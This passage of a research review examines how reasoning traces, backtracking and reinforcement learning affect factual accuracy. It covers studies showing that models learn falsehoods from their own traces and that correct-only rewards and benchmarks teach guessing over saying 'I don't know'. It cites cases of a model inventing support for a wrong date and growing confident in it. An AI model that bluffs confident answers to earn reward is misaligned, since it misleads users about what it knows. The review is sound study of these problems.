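Their definition leaves out important backtracking that happens before the model states an answer. If a model corrects a multiplication halfway through a solution, the correction counts as part of the first try. The results therefore do not show that backtracking is useless in mathematics. Even late reflection has some value. Qwen3-8B solved 84.7% of the problems with its full trace, but 80.9% when a program stopped it at the first candidate answer. The extra thinking thus cut the error rate from 19.1% to 15.3%, preventing about a fifth of the errors. This may be an overestimate, because the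 program could stop a trace too early.

### The missing check

Atmakuru and Goyal argue that backtracking does not help a model correct its answers to factual questions, where it has nothing to reread the way it can reread the letters of "raspberry".

*The First Impression Problem* (2025) includes a real trace in which a model counted the r's in "strawberry" and found three, at positions 3, 8 and 9. The model then said it remembered the word as having two, recounted, doubted the result again and wondered whether the correct spelling had only one r after the e, before finally answering three. Having the written word helped because the model could spell it out and count again each time the false memory returned.

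There is a mathematical version of the argument about recall in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, by Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025). They consider arbitrary facts, such as a particular person's birthday, that no one can infer from the question or from other facts. Everything a model writes about such a fact comes from the question and its weights. However long it thinks, its answer can't contain more information about the truth than the weights do. If m answers are equally likely beforehand and the model holds I bits of information about which is correct, then:

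error rate ≥ 1 − (I + 1) ÷ log₂ m

If a model knows nothing about a person's birthday, which could be any of 365 dates, its error rate is at least 88% regardless of the length of its reasoning trace. This bound is loose, since a blind guess would be wrong 99.7% of the time.

The limit does not restrict mathematics in the same way, because the question already determines the answer and the model only has to work it out. The limit also allows backtracking to help with facts that the weights contain but the model fails to retrieve at first. Zhao and colleagues call such cases compute-limited, and call a case information-limited when the model holds too little information about the answer. The theorem therefore supports Atmakuru and Goyal's argument for facts the model never stored, but not for all recall. Their own experiments do not show whether backtracking improves the answer, because they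 measured whether models retain the false statements they retract.

### Facts that can check one another

Few facts are completely arbitrary. Many are connected to others that the model may also remember, and these connections can provide a check.

Dates are a simple case. A model can recall the year Clara Schumann died directly, or it can add her forty years as a widow to 1856, the year her husband died. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each method gives the right year 60% of the time and that their errors are independent. Both are then right in 36% of cases, exactly one in 48% and neither in 16%. If two wrong answers rarely match, agreement is strong evidence that the year is right, and disagreement is a reason to look for a third fact or abstain.

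However, the errors may not be independent. If the model first writes the wrong year, 1886, everything it recalls afterwards depends partly on that text. It may then wrongly recall that she outlived her husband by thirty years, and the check would confirm the mistake.

A model can use a list it has recalled to find what is missing. Asked to name the American presidents from 1961 to 1981, it might give Kennedy, Johnson, Nixon and Carter. If it adds their dates, it will find that Nixon left office in 1974 and Carter took office in 1977, so the list is incomplete. The model can then ask who was president from 1974 to 1977, and this more specific question may bring up Gerald Ford where the original one did not.

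A model may also recognize an answer it does not produce first. Asked for the capital of Australia, it might begin with Sydney, the best-known city, then list Melbourne and Canberra and recognize Canberra as the capital. Proposing and rejecting candidates turns an open question into something like a multiple-choice one. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) estimates that thinking lets reasoning models recover 40–65% of the facts they have stored but can't state directly, though not necessarily by rejecting candidates.

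Cui and Ye (2026), in *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models*, observed a similar process in a 3.5-billion-parameter model that reasons internally rather than in text. At each of 30 internal steps, they measured the probability the model gave to each of four options. Asked how to classify starfish, the model first favored "fish" and then switched to "echinoderm", the correct answer. Such switches occurred in 32% of cases, and the model's answers were 34% more accurate in those cases than in the rest. The abandoned option was usually the wrong one closest in meaning to the question.

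This is encouraging but limited evidence for recall. The 260 questions mixed facts and definitions with logic, arithmetic and trick questions, and Cui and Ye do not report results for each type separately. Only 52% of the switches ended on the correct option. If the 34% difference is relative, the model was right in only about 39% of the cases without a switch, compared with 25% for random guessing. Most importantly, the correct answer was always among the options, whereas a model answering an open question must first generate it.

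### Asking models to reflect on factual answers

Experiments with open questions have given mixed results. In the dissertation *Beyond Surface Alignment*, Yang (2026) tested reflection on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts. The model, a June 2023 version of GPT-3.5, predated reasoning training. It answered each question four times, criticized each answer separately and then gave a final answer based on the answers and criticisms. Accuracy was 76.2%, compared with 80.3% for a single direct answer and 80.8% for a final answer based on the four answers alone.

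The same procedure improved answers on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, raising their average similarity to the reference answers from 66.8 to 72.8 on one automatic measure. This is plausibly another case of recognition, in which the model identifies a popular myth once it has written it down.

Yang also divided the HotpotQA questions by difficulty and by how many of the four first answers were right. On easy questions, reflection helped only when most but not all of the first answers were wrong. On hard ones, it generally helped unless all four were right. Part of this pattern is unavoidable, since a revision can't improve on four right answers or do worse than four wrong ones, so the difference between easy and hard questions is more informative. In another test with ten candidate answers, some deliberately wrong, reflection began to do harm once about 20% of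 the candidates were right for easy questions and about 50% for hard ones.

Doubt from outside the model can also mislead it. Aneesh and colleagues told their chemistry model that its answer was wrong, whether or not it was. This reduced the fully trained model's accuracy by 9.2 points compared with a neutral request to review the answer. The model often gave up a correct answer even though the message contained no information about the reaction.

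### Longer thinking on factual questions

Zhao and colleagues tested longer thinking in 14 reasoning models from 2025, none of which had access to documents or search. They used SimpleQA and two other sets of factual questions, one of which also requires multi-step reasoning. Depending on the model, they lengthened its thinking by raising the effort setting, increasing the token budget or appending "Wait" when it would have stopped.

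Most models did not become consistently more accurate when they thought longer. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote more than eight times as many reasoning tokens with almost no change in accuracy. The main exceptions were two Gemini 2.5 models, which gained more than 6 points on SimpleQA when their thinking budget rose from 256 to 1,024 tokens, apparently because the smaller budget often cut them off. They gained nothing more at 2,048. Zhao and colleagues note that some thinking can still be better than none, and *Thinking to Recall* (2026) likewise found that reasoning widens the range of facts a model can produce.

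With longer thinking, wrong answers often became more common. On SimpleQA, their share rose by 9 percentage points for GPT-5, 12 for o3-mini, more than 15 for GPT-5 mini and 25 for gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. For gpt-oss-20b, 95% of the new errors were on questions it had previously declined to answer. The share fell for two models, by 4.4 points for Grok-3 mini and by more than 12 for a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1. But in about nine out of ten cases where these two avoided an earlier error, they did so by declining to answer. Longer thinking thus mainly changed how willing the models were to answer.

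The traces of gpt-oss-20b suggest why it became more willing. In one, the model wrote that a researcher had received an honor "maybe in 2005", then invented support for that date and ended up "fairly sure" of it, though it was wrong. Zhao and colleagues compare this to confirmation bias, the human tendency to favor evidence for what one already believes. Yao and colleagues also describe reasoning models that keep repeating the same flawed reasoning.

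Zhao and colleagues also report that wrong answers first appear earlier in longer traces, at 17.2% of the way through on SimpleQA, compared with 45.7% in shorter ones. This is weaker evidence of confirmation bias than it seems, because the model's traces were more than eight times as long at high effort. An answer that appeared after the same number of tokens would have moved from 45.7% to less than 6%, so the averages suggest that wrong answers came later in absolute terms. The model also kept returning to its wrong answers, often with new invented details, which is better evidence of the bias.

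Zhao and colleagues found that more thinking made GPT-5 mini more accurate on questions about hard-to-find facts only when it had a search tool. With search, more thinking raised accuracy from 41.2% to 53.0% and cut the share of wrong answers from 16.6% to 8.0%. Without search, nearly 20 times as many reasoning tokens left accuracy unchanged and raised the share of wrong answers by more than 10 percentage points.

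## Whether models learn the false statements in their own reasoning

In a November 2026 study, Atmakuru and Goyal tested whether reinforcement learning teaches a model the falsehoods in its own reasoning traces. Their results are the most direct evidence on the second, third and fourth premises: that traces contain falsehoods even when the answer is right, that retracting a falsehood does not undo its effect, and that training makes the model more likely to repeat it.

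### Earlier work on unfamiliar facts

Researchers already knew that fine-tuning can make a model hallucinate more. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) trained models on closed-book questions and varied the share of answers that were new to the model. The models learned new facts much more slowly than facts that fitted what they already knew. As they learned the new facts, their tendency to hallucinate rose linearly.

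*Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (2024) suggests that when a model faces a question it cannot answer, it tends to imitate the responses it learned for unfamiliar questions during fine-tuning. It invents a confident, specific answer if those responses were confident and specific, and is more likely to say "I don't know" if that was the response it learned.

Training a model on new facts can also make it less accurate on facts it already knew. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) attributes much of this harm to interference between facts with similar content, and finds that a model forgets more when the new facts overlap more with the stored ones. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites evidence that a newly learned answer becomes more probable even in unrelated contexts.

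In these studies, the new facts came from a dataset. In reinforcement learning, the model trains on text it wrote itself, which should contain fewer facts that are new to it. But the model makes up some of the statements in that text, and Atmakuru and Goyal were the first to systematically measure whether it then learns them.

### How the experiment worked

The team used six open models with 4 to 30 billion parameters, four from the Qwen3 family and two from Olmo. They trained each model separately on TriviaQA and on QuALITY, using 3,609 questions from each set and keeping 1,000 for testing.

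For TriviaQA, the team started from the developers' finished versions of the models. For QuALITY, which covers 265 stories and articles, they took versions that had only been pre-trained and trained them further on these texts. They then gave the models a cold start on short explanations (72 words on average) of the right answers. GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, wrote the explanations with access to the full text.

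For both sets, the team then ran GRPO with eight rollouts per question and a reward that ignored the content of the trace. They made one pass through the training questions and saved eight checkpoints, or copies of the model, at equal intervals.

For each training question that had both correct and wrong rollouts, the team picked a correct rollout at random and had GPT-4.1-mini extract a false statement from its reasoning trace. On QuALITY, GPT-4.1-mini compared the trace with the original text. On TriviaQA, it proposed three candidates and checked them with a web search, and the team picked one of those confirmed false at random. This gave between 1,407 and 2,435 statements per model on QuALITY and between 552 and 1,003 on TriviaQA.

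To build a control set, the team also had successive checkpoints answer the 1,000 test questions and extracted false statements from these traces in the same way. The models never trained on the test questions, so no reward applied to these statements.

GPT-4.1-mini then turned every false statement into a multiple-choice question, with the falsehood as one option and three others that it made up. If a trace had put Mount Everest in Arizona, for example, the question might ask where Everest is and include Arizona as an option. Each checkpoint answered every question. In the study, a model "recalls" a falsehood if it picks that falsehood as its answer.

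### The memorization score

To measure learning, Atmakuru and Goyal compare a model's recall of a falsehood before and after the update that rewarded it:

memorization score = average recall at all later checkpoints − recall at the last checkpoint before the update

Recall is 1 if the model picks the falsehood and 0 if it picks anything else. The table gives invented results for three statements as an example.

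| Statement | Recall before | Recall at later checkpoints | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, written between checkpoints 2 and 3 | 0 | 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1 | 0.83 − 0 = 0.83 |
| B, written between checkpoints 5 and 6 | 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 1 − 1 = 0 |
| C, written between checkpoints 6 and 7 | 1 | 0, 1 | 0.5 − 1 = −0.5 |

The average of the three scores is 0.11, or 11 percentage points. Because the score is averaged over all later checkpoints, a falsehood that the model picks once and then drops adds little to it. A falsehood that the model already picked before the update, like B or C, cannot score above zero.

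### What the models learned

In the main result, falsehoods from correct rollouts scored an average of 4.83 points, compared with 0.17 for the control set. The table also includes a comparison from the study's appendix, which uses falsehoods from rollouts with wrong answers.

| Model | QuALITY: correct rollouts | QuALITY: control | QuALITY: wrong rollouts | TriviaQA: correct rollouts | TriviaQA: control | TriviaQA: wrong rollouts |
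|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 5.85 | 0.89 | 0.61 | 3.19 | −0.70 | −3.01 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.14 | 0.24 | 1.15 | 3.71 | −0.76 | −2.18 |
| Qwen3-14B | 5.52 | 0.58 | −0.40 | 3.56 | 0.09 | −2.38 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 4.44 | 0.56 | −1.30 | 3.77 | −0.23 | −2.55 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 5.11 | −0.02 | −0.23 | 4.24 | 0.66 | −0.09 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 6.88 | 0.55 | −0.86 | 5.58 | 0.14 | −1.69 |
| Average | 5.66 | 0.47 | −0.17 | 4.01 | −0.13 | −1.98 |

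The score for correct rollouts is positive for every model on both sets of questions, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The result also held when the team replaced GRPO with PPO, an older algorithm that estimates advantages differently. With PPO, the average scores were 5.6 on QuALITY and 4.1 on TriviaQA.

The models had often favored these falsehoods before the update. On average, they picked the false option 74% of the time on QuALITY and 40% on TriviaQA, compared with 25% for random guessing. Reinforcement learning therefore mostly strengthened existing tendencies. The two average increases differ more when measured against how far recall could rise. Recall rose by 5.66 points on QuALITY, about a fifth of the possible 26, and by 4.01 points on TriviaQA, about a fifteenth of the possible 60.

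The control set has weaknesses. On QuALITY, recall of the control statements rose by an average of 7.5 points over training, compared with 11.3 points for the statements from correct rollouts. For Olmo-3-7B-Think on TriviaQA, recall rose slightly more for the control statements (7.2 points) than for the others (6.7). Atmakuru and Goyal attribute the early part of this rise to sharpening, a general tendency of reinforcement learning to concentrate a model's probability on outputs it already favored. The control set's design may also have contributed, because they drew many of the statements from later checkpoints, which naturally agree with their own claims more than the starting model does.

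The memorization score leaves out most of this drift because it starts from the checkpoint just before each update. But the drift shows that a model can come to favor a falsehood without any reward for that statement. A second comparison, of statements from the same questions and the same stage of training, is therefore useful.

### Falsehoods from wrong rollouts

The wrong rollouts provide this comparison. GRPO makes them less probable, so if the reward causes the learning, recall of their falsehoods should not rise. It stayed about level on QuALITY and fell by about 2 points on TriviaQA. This is strong evidence that the sign of the advantage matters, and that the models did not simply learn whatever they happened to write. (Two of the TriviaQA scores, −3.01 and −2.18, are the exact negatives of scores for the same two models in another of the study's tests, so there may be a copying error.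 The average of the other four is −1.7.)

The headline increase of 4.83 points applies only to false statements from correct rollouts. Training lowers or barely changes the recall of false statements from wrong rollouts. If correct and wrong rollouts contained equal numbers of false statements, the average change would be about 2.7 points on QuALITY and 1.0 on TriviaQA. Wrong rollouts seem likely to contain more of them, which would make the average lower still.

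On both sets, recall rose more for falsehoods from correct rollouts than it fell for those from wrong ones, so the offset was only partial. The extraction method may exaggerate the difference. GPT-4.1-mini was instructed to extract false statements that were central to how the model reached its answer, and these are more likely than incidental errors to be concentrated in rollouts with that answer.

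### How common the falsehoods are

The second premise requires falsehoods to be common in traces that lead to a correct answer. To check this, the team had a language model label every sentence in 200 correct rollouts from each model on each set. The labeler marked 27% to 46% of the sentences as false on TriviaQA, depending on which model wrote them, and 44% to 55% on QuALITY.

Traces on TriviaQA averaged 9 to 13 sentences, three to five of them labeled false. Traces on QuALITY had two or three sentences, one or two of them labeled false.

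Both sets of labels are rough. The labeling model could not search the web for the TriviaQA sentences because searching for each one would have cost too much. On QuALITY, it labeled a sentence false if the text did not support it, so it could have marked reasonable inferences as false. But even if half of the TriviaQA labels were mistaken, a typical trace with a correct answer would still contain about two falsehoods, so the second premise holds for these models.

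The high rate on QuALITY may be partly due to how the models were prepared. Further training on the texts made them much better at continuing a passage word for word, but barely changed their accuracy on the test questions. The cold start then trained them on explanations full of specific details from the texts. If models imitate how their training examples handle unfamiliar questions, as *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* found, these explanations would have taught them to supply details whether or not they could recall any. Atmakuru and Goyal did not test this.

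### Retracted statements

One trace in the study contains both a falsehood and its retraction. When asked which island separates the two largest waterfalls at Niagara, the model wrote that the two largest were probably the Horseshoe Falls and the Bridal Veil Falls. It then wrote "No wait" and correctly replaced Bridal Veil with the American Falls. After expressing some doubt about another island, it gave the correct answer, Goat Island.

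To test the third premise, the team extracted new pairs of false statements from the TriviaQA traces. In each pair, the model had retracted one statement but not the other. The average memorization scores were 3.83 points for retracted statements and 3.91 for the others. The difference was at most 0.18 points for any model and was never statistically significant.

Labeling errors could hide a real difference, but probably not a large one. One researcher checked 200 statements by hand and found that 87% of the "retracted" labels and 91% of the "not retracted" labels were correct. If every mislabeled statement belonged in the other group, the observed difference would be about 78% of the true one. The largest observed difference, 0.18 points, would then mean a true difference of about 0.23 points.

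A retraction gives little protection because it comes after the false sentence, while training adjusts the probability of each token given only the text before it. In the Niagara trace, training makes the model more likely to write the false sentence and, after writing it, more likely to retract it. The second change does not undo the first. If the model later makes the same claim in a different context, the retraction may not follow.

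Research on other kinds of training gives this result some support. *Negation neglect*, a post on the forum LessWrong, discusses models that fail to learn negations. *Believe It or Not* (2025), which studied how fine-tuning on synthetic documents can implant false beliefs, found that the apparent credibility of a document's sources made little difference to how well models learned the false fact. However, documents that were inconsistent with the false story worked less well. A trace that makes a claim and then withdraws it is also inconsistent, so one might have expected retraction to help more than it did.

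Atmakuru and Goyal deliberately left backtracking out of the cold start for QuALITY, and the traces contained too little of it to analyze. Yet QuALITY had the higher memorization scores. Models can therefore learn their own falsehoods with little or no backtracking, and backtracking does not prevent it. Backtracking could still make the problem worse overall by adding false statements that the model would not otherwise have written, but the study does not show whether it does. To find out, researchers would need to train the same model with and without backtracking and compare the number of falsehoods it learns.

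### Hard questions, later training and a KL penalty

The models learned falsehoods more strongly from hard questions, where fewer of the eight rollouts were correct. This may be because GRPO gives correct rollouts a larger advantage when they are rare. But a model also usually knows less about the subjects of hard questions, so its beliefs about them may be easier to change. Leaving out hard questions would reduce the improvement in recall, much of which comes from them.

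The team next tested whether the models forget these falsehoods as training continues. During a second pass through the training questions, recall generally stayed level or rose. For Qwen3-4B on QuALITY, recall of the earliest group of falsehoods was 70% at the first checkpoint after the update and 75% at the end of the second pass. But because the second pass used the same questions, the model may have written some of the same falsehoods again and received a reward for them again. The experiment therefore does not show how long a falsehood would last if the model moved on to other questions.

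Some developers add a KL penalty to GRPO, which limits how far the model moves from its starting point. The team tested one on QuALITY with a commonly used weight of 0.001. The average memorization score fell only from 5.66 to 5.14, and for one of the six models it rose slightly. A larger penalty might reduce memorization more, but it would also limit the learning that training is meant to produce.

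### Choosing "None of the above"

In another test, the team replaced one of the made-up options in each question with "None of the above", which they treated as a form of abstention. After training had rewarded a falsehood, the models chose this option 7.23 percentage points less often on average. The largest fall was for Qwen3-30B-A3B on QuALITY, from 42% to 24%. In the control set, the average change was 0.07 points.

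For falsehoods from wrong rollouts, the models chose "None of the above" about 7.9 points more often on average after the update. Training therefore did not make the models less cautious in general, since they became more likely to accept some falsehoods but also more likely to reject others.

"None of the above" is also an imperfect measure of abstention. Choosing it is justified only if the model can rule out the other three options, which is a factual judgment. A model with no information about the subject can't do that, so the honest response would be "I don't know", which was not an option.

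### What the multiple-choice questions can show

The result is unlikely to come from bad labels or from quirks in the questions. One researcher looked up 200 of the TriviaQA statements that GPT-4.1-mini had labeled false, and 98% were false. Shuffling the order of the options changed the memorization scores by 0.13 points on average, and writing new options for two of the models changed them by 0.15.

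A larger uncertainty is how to interpret a model's choice of a false option, because in most of the questions all four options were false. The true answer was among them in only 39 of the 200 TriviaQA questions that the team examined, and in none of the QuALITY questions. A rise in recall therefore usually means that the model became more likely to choose its own false statement over other false ones. It might still give the right answer if it were asked the question without the options.

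Before training, the models picked the truth in 27 of the 39 questions that did include it, and their own falsehood in 8. After one pass through the training questions, they picked the truth in 15 and the falsehood in 14. The sample is small, but it suggests that a falsehood can displace a fact that the model could previously identify.

Atmakuru and Goyal also measured learning without multiple-choice options, by tracking the probability that a model would generate each falsehood when given the original question. For falsehoods from correct rollouts, this probability rose sharply after the update and stayed higher, while the control set showed no comparable increase. This measure is closer to ordinary use, but it does not show how often a model would state the falsehood in an answer to a user, because a statement can become several times more probable and still be rare.

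The fourth premise is therefore only partly established. Training makes the models more likely to favor the same falsehoods when a new question raises them, and to generate them in response to the original question. It remains untested whether the models also repeat these falsehoods more often in free-form answers to other questions.

### Accuracy in the same runs

The same training left every model more accurate on both QuALITY and TriviaQA. On the 1,000 test questions, accuracy rose by an average of 7.0 points on QuALITY and 1.7 on TriviaQA during the first pass, when the team measured memorization. By the end of the second pass, the average gains were 8.93 and 3.22 points.

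These gains cannot be compared directly with the memorization scores. Test accuracy is the share of ordinary questions a model gets right, while the memorization score covers only statements the team selected because they were false. A model could learn thousands of falsehoods about details and still answer more test questions correctly. For example, it might name Goat Island more reliably but also become more likely to claim that the Bridal Veil Falls are one of the two largest at Niagara. A user would notice that error only by asking about the waterfalls or reading an explanation that mentions them.

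Still, the gains suggest that the learned falsehoods did not spread widely to other facts. If they had, accuracy on unseen questions should have fallen, and it did not. The evidence is stronger for TriviaQA than for QuALITY. QuALITY's test questions offer four options, so part of the gain there may come from learning what correct options tend to look like.

Atmakuru and Goyal also did not train any model to answer without a reasoning trace, a comparison they need to support their broader argument that a training recipe designed for reasoning is to blame. Such a model would have no trace in which to write falsehoods, though it might also improve less. The study therefore shows that rewarding traces teaches models some of the falsehoods in them, but not that these models end up believing more falsehoods than they would if trained to answer without traces.

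As of early December 2026, no one appears to have published a replication or a reply. The largest model in the study has 30 billion parameters, and each run used a few thousand questions of a single type. Commercial developers train larger models on a mixture of subjects, where a given fact may appear in many questions. This repetition could reinforce a falsehood. It could also correct the falsehood, because a false belief that doesn't prevent a correct answer to one question may lead to a wrong answer to another.

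## Why rewards for correct answers discourage saying "I don't know"

The fifth premise is that a reward for correct answers alone teaches a model to guess when it should admit ignorance.

### The expected reward for a guess

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* gives the example of a model asked for the birthday of someone it has no information about. A guess such as September 10 has about a 1 in 365 chance of earning credit, but "I don't know" never earns any.

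Let p be the model's chance of being right. If a right answer earns 1 and anything else earns 0, the expected reward is p for answering and 0 for saying "I don't know", so answering earns more on average whenever p is above zero.

A penalty for wrong answers changes the calculation. Suppose a right answer earns 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −1. The expected reward for answering is then p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1, so answering pays only if the model is more than 50% likely to be right. With a penalty of L points, the expected reward is p − L(1 − p), and answering pays when p is above L ÷ (1 + L). To move this threshold to a chosen level t, a developer sets L ÷ (1 + L) equal to t and solves for the penalty:

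L = t ÷ (1 − t)

A threshold of 75% needs a penalty of 3 points, and a threshold of 90% needs a penalty of 9.

### How GRPO treats abstention

GRPO scores each rollout against the others in its group, so the advantage an abstention gets depends on the other rollouts. The table shows the advantages in three groups of eight rollouts. The two-level reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 otherwise. The three-level reward is 1, 0 or −1, as above.

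| Group | Reward | Right answer | Wrong answer | Abstention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 wrong, 2 abstentions | Two-level | – | 0 | 0 |
| 6 wrong, 2 abstentions | Three-level | – | −0.58 | 1.73 |
| 1 right, 5 wrong, 2 abstentions | Two-level | 2.65 | −0.38 | −0.38 |
| 1 right, 5 wrong, 2 abstentions | Three-level | 2.12 | −0.71 | 0.71 |
| 5 right, 1 wrong, 2 abstentions | Two-level | 0.77 | −1.29 | −1.29 |
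| 5 right, 1 wrong, 2 abstentions | Three-level | 0.71 | −2.12 | −0.71 |

In the first group, the two-level reward is 0 for every rollout, so it does not change the model. The three-level rewards have a mean of −0.75 and a standard deviation of about 0.43, which gives each abstention an advantage of 0.75 ÷ 0.43, or about 1.73. In the second group, one guess succeeds, so the two-level reward gives abstentions the same negative advantage as errors.

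The two-level reward therefore never favors abstention, and it discourages it whenever another rollout in the group is correct. On multiple-choice questions, blind guessing often produces a correct rollout.

With the three-level reward, an abstention has a positive advantage whenever wrong answers outnumber right ones. With a penalty of L for wrong answers, its advantage is positive whenever right answers make up less than L ÷ (1 + L) of the attempts. The same threshold therefore applies in GRPO, with the group's success rate replacing the model's confidence. A group of eight estimates that rate only roughly, so training will sometimes reinforce the wrong choice.

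GRPO also cannot reinforce abstention unless the model abstains in some of its sampled attempts. If a model abstains in 1% of attempts, only about 8% of groups of eight attempts contain an abstention. Once training has driven abstention close to zero, a new reward may take a long time to bring it back.

### Benchmarks that reward guessing

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, apply the same reasoning to benchmarks. They trace many hallucinations to pre-training. For example, if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, they expect a pre-trained model to be wrong about at least 20% of birthdays. Later training could teach the model to abstain on such questions, but benchmarks that count only right answers favor guessing, much as school exams do. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth,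 WildBench, may score an abstention below an answer with factual errors.

This argument is mainly about how developers choose between models and methods. In a talk on the same work, *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Vempala makes the more direct claim that post-training penalizes "I don't know" as much as an error. Even if developers changed their training rewards, benchmarks would still give them a reason to prefer models that guess.

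*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a later version published in *Nature*, uses two OpenAI models to illustrate the problem. On SimpleQA, o4-mini answered 20.6% of questions correctly and 76.8% incorrectly, and declined to answer 2.6%. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% incorrectly, and declined 63.2%. o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy even though it made almost four times as many errors.

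When the team told both models to guess if unsure, GPT-5-mini's accuracy rose to 21.8%, slightly above o4-mini's 20.2%, but its error rate rose to 76.7%. If its other answers stayed the same, only about 9% of the answers it had withheld would have been right. Abstaining on those questions would therefore have scored better than guessing if each wrong answer lost more than about a tenth of a point.

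Kalai and colleagues also tested a simple way to reduce hallucinations in four leading models of the time. Each model answered every SimpleQA question twice and abstained if it judged its two answers inconsistent. The table shows average scores before and after adding this check. The last column gives scores when each question stated the scoring rule, a format the team calls an open rubric.

| Model | Accuracy | Errors cost 1 point, rule not stated | Errors cost 1 point, rule stated |
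|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The check lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer judged on accuracy would have a reason not to use it. Kalai and colleagues recommend open rubrics, but in this test the check improved scores when errors were penalized, whether or not the question stated the rule. Even without the check, stating the rule raised every model's score, because the models abstained more when told that errors would be penalized. They were still overconfident. Without the check, all four scored below zero at stated penalties of 3 and 9 points and would have scored higher by abstaining on every question.

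### Replies to Kalai and colleagues

*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) agrees that grading answers only as right or wrong makes guessing the best strategy. It adds that training on human preferences can also reward confident answers, whether or not they are correct. If so, new benchmarks alone would not solve the problem.

*Stemming Hallucination in Language Models Using a Licensing Oracle* (2025) instead attributes hallucination to the architecture of language models and cites a proof that it is inevitable. Kalai and colleagues counter that a system would never hallucinate if it answered a fixed set of questions from a database, used a calculator for arithmetic and said "I don't know" to everything else.

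Much of this disagreement is about definitions. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) explains that the proof defines a hallucination as any mismatch between a model's output and the true answer. Taken literally, that includes "I don't know". The proof therefore shows that a model cannot always give the true answer, but not that it must guess.

A third objection is commercial. According to Futurism's *Cure Worse Than the Disease*, Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield thinks users would soon abandon a chatbot that declined even 30% of their questions, and that measuring uncertainty would raise computing costs. GPT-5-mini's 63% on SimpleQA does not show how often a cautious model would decline in ordinary use, because OpenAI chose difficult questions for that test. But a company might still, for Xing's reasons, set a lower confidence threshold for answering than accuracy alone would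 justify.

### Refusals before and after training on mathematics

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, measured how reinforcement learning on mathematics affects how often models decline to answer. They trained four models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on competition problems, using the PPO algorithm and a reward for correct answers. To create unanswerable problems, they had OpenAI's o3-mini alter ordinary ones, for example by deleting a number needed for the solution. Human reviewers checked a sample of these alterations and judged 87% successful. The team told the models to reply "I don't know" if they did not know the answer.

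Training lowered every model's refusal rate on unanswerable questions, in some cases by more than 80%. These declines are relative, and the rates were low to begin with. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, for instance, refused 30% of a set of unanswerable word problems before training and 8% afterwards.

The team then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones and rewarded "I don't know" on those. The table compares ordinary training with this mixture.

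| Model | Refusals, unanswerable word problems | Refusals, unanswerable factual questions | Accuracy, AMC 2023 competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 81% | 1% → 94% | 55% → 47% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% → 85% | 9% → 99% | 57% → 50% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% → 79% | 1% → 70% | 15% → 12% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 4% | 16% → 35% | 57% → 47% |

After training on the mixture, the three larger models refused far more often than they had before any reinforcement learning. The smallest model barely changed until unanswerable problems made up 30% of its training data. Most accuracy losses on the other mathematics tests were 5 points or less, but larger shares of unanswerable problems caused larger losses. At a 50% share, Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy fell from about 55% to 45%.

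The rise in refusals on factual questions is weak evidence that a model can recognize when it never stored a fact, such as a particular person's birthday. The questions tested, such as where all aliens are located, have no known answer, so a model can recognize them from the wording. Shi and colleagues also did not test answerable factual questions, so a model that had learned to refuse every factual question would have scored 100%.

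Their reward also leaves some of the incentive to guess. If a problem has a solution, a wrong answer and an abstention both score 0, even when the model can't find the solution. The method therefore teaches a model to spot defective questions more directly than it teaches the model to admit ignorance.

### Penalizing wrong answers

In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested the three-level reward by using GRPO to train a Llama model and a Qwen model on CRAG, a set of factual questions. They then tested both models on CRAG and three other such sets, with and without retrieved documents. The table shows average percentages across the four sets, with the share of abstentions calculated from the other two figures.

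| Model and training | Closed-book: right | Closed-book: wrong | Closed-book: abstained | With documents: right | With documents: wrong | With documents: abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.1-8B-Instruct, untrained | 32.1 | 53.1 | 14.8 | 37.7 | 54.1 | 8.2 |
| Llama, two-level reward | 36.7 | 63.3 | 0.0 | 52.2 | 47.7 | 0.1 |
| Llama, three-level reward | 31.0 | 20.5 | 48.5 | 44.4 | 18.8 | 36.8 |
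| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, untrained | 22.7 | 61.4 | 15.9 | 38.6 | 46.5 | 14.9 |
| Qwen, two-level reward | 28.6 | 70.6 | 0.8 | 47.9 | 50.1 | 2.0 |
| Qwen, three-level reward | 18.6 | 12.9 | 68.5 | 37.6 | 14.6 | 47.8 |

The closed-book results for the two-level reward are the most direct evidence for the fifth premise. Both models almost stopped abstaining. Right answers rose by 4.6 points for Llama and 5.9 for Qwen, but wrong answers rose by 10.2 and 9.2. In the tests with documents, however, Llama's wrong answers fell, apparently because it became much better at finding the answer in the text.

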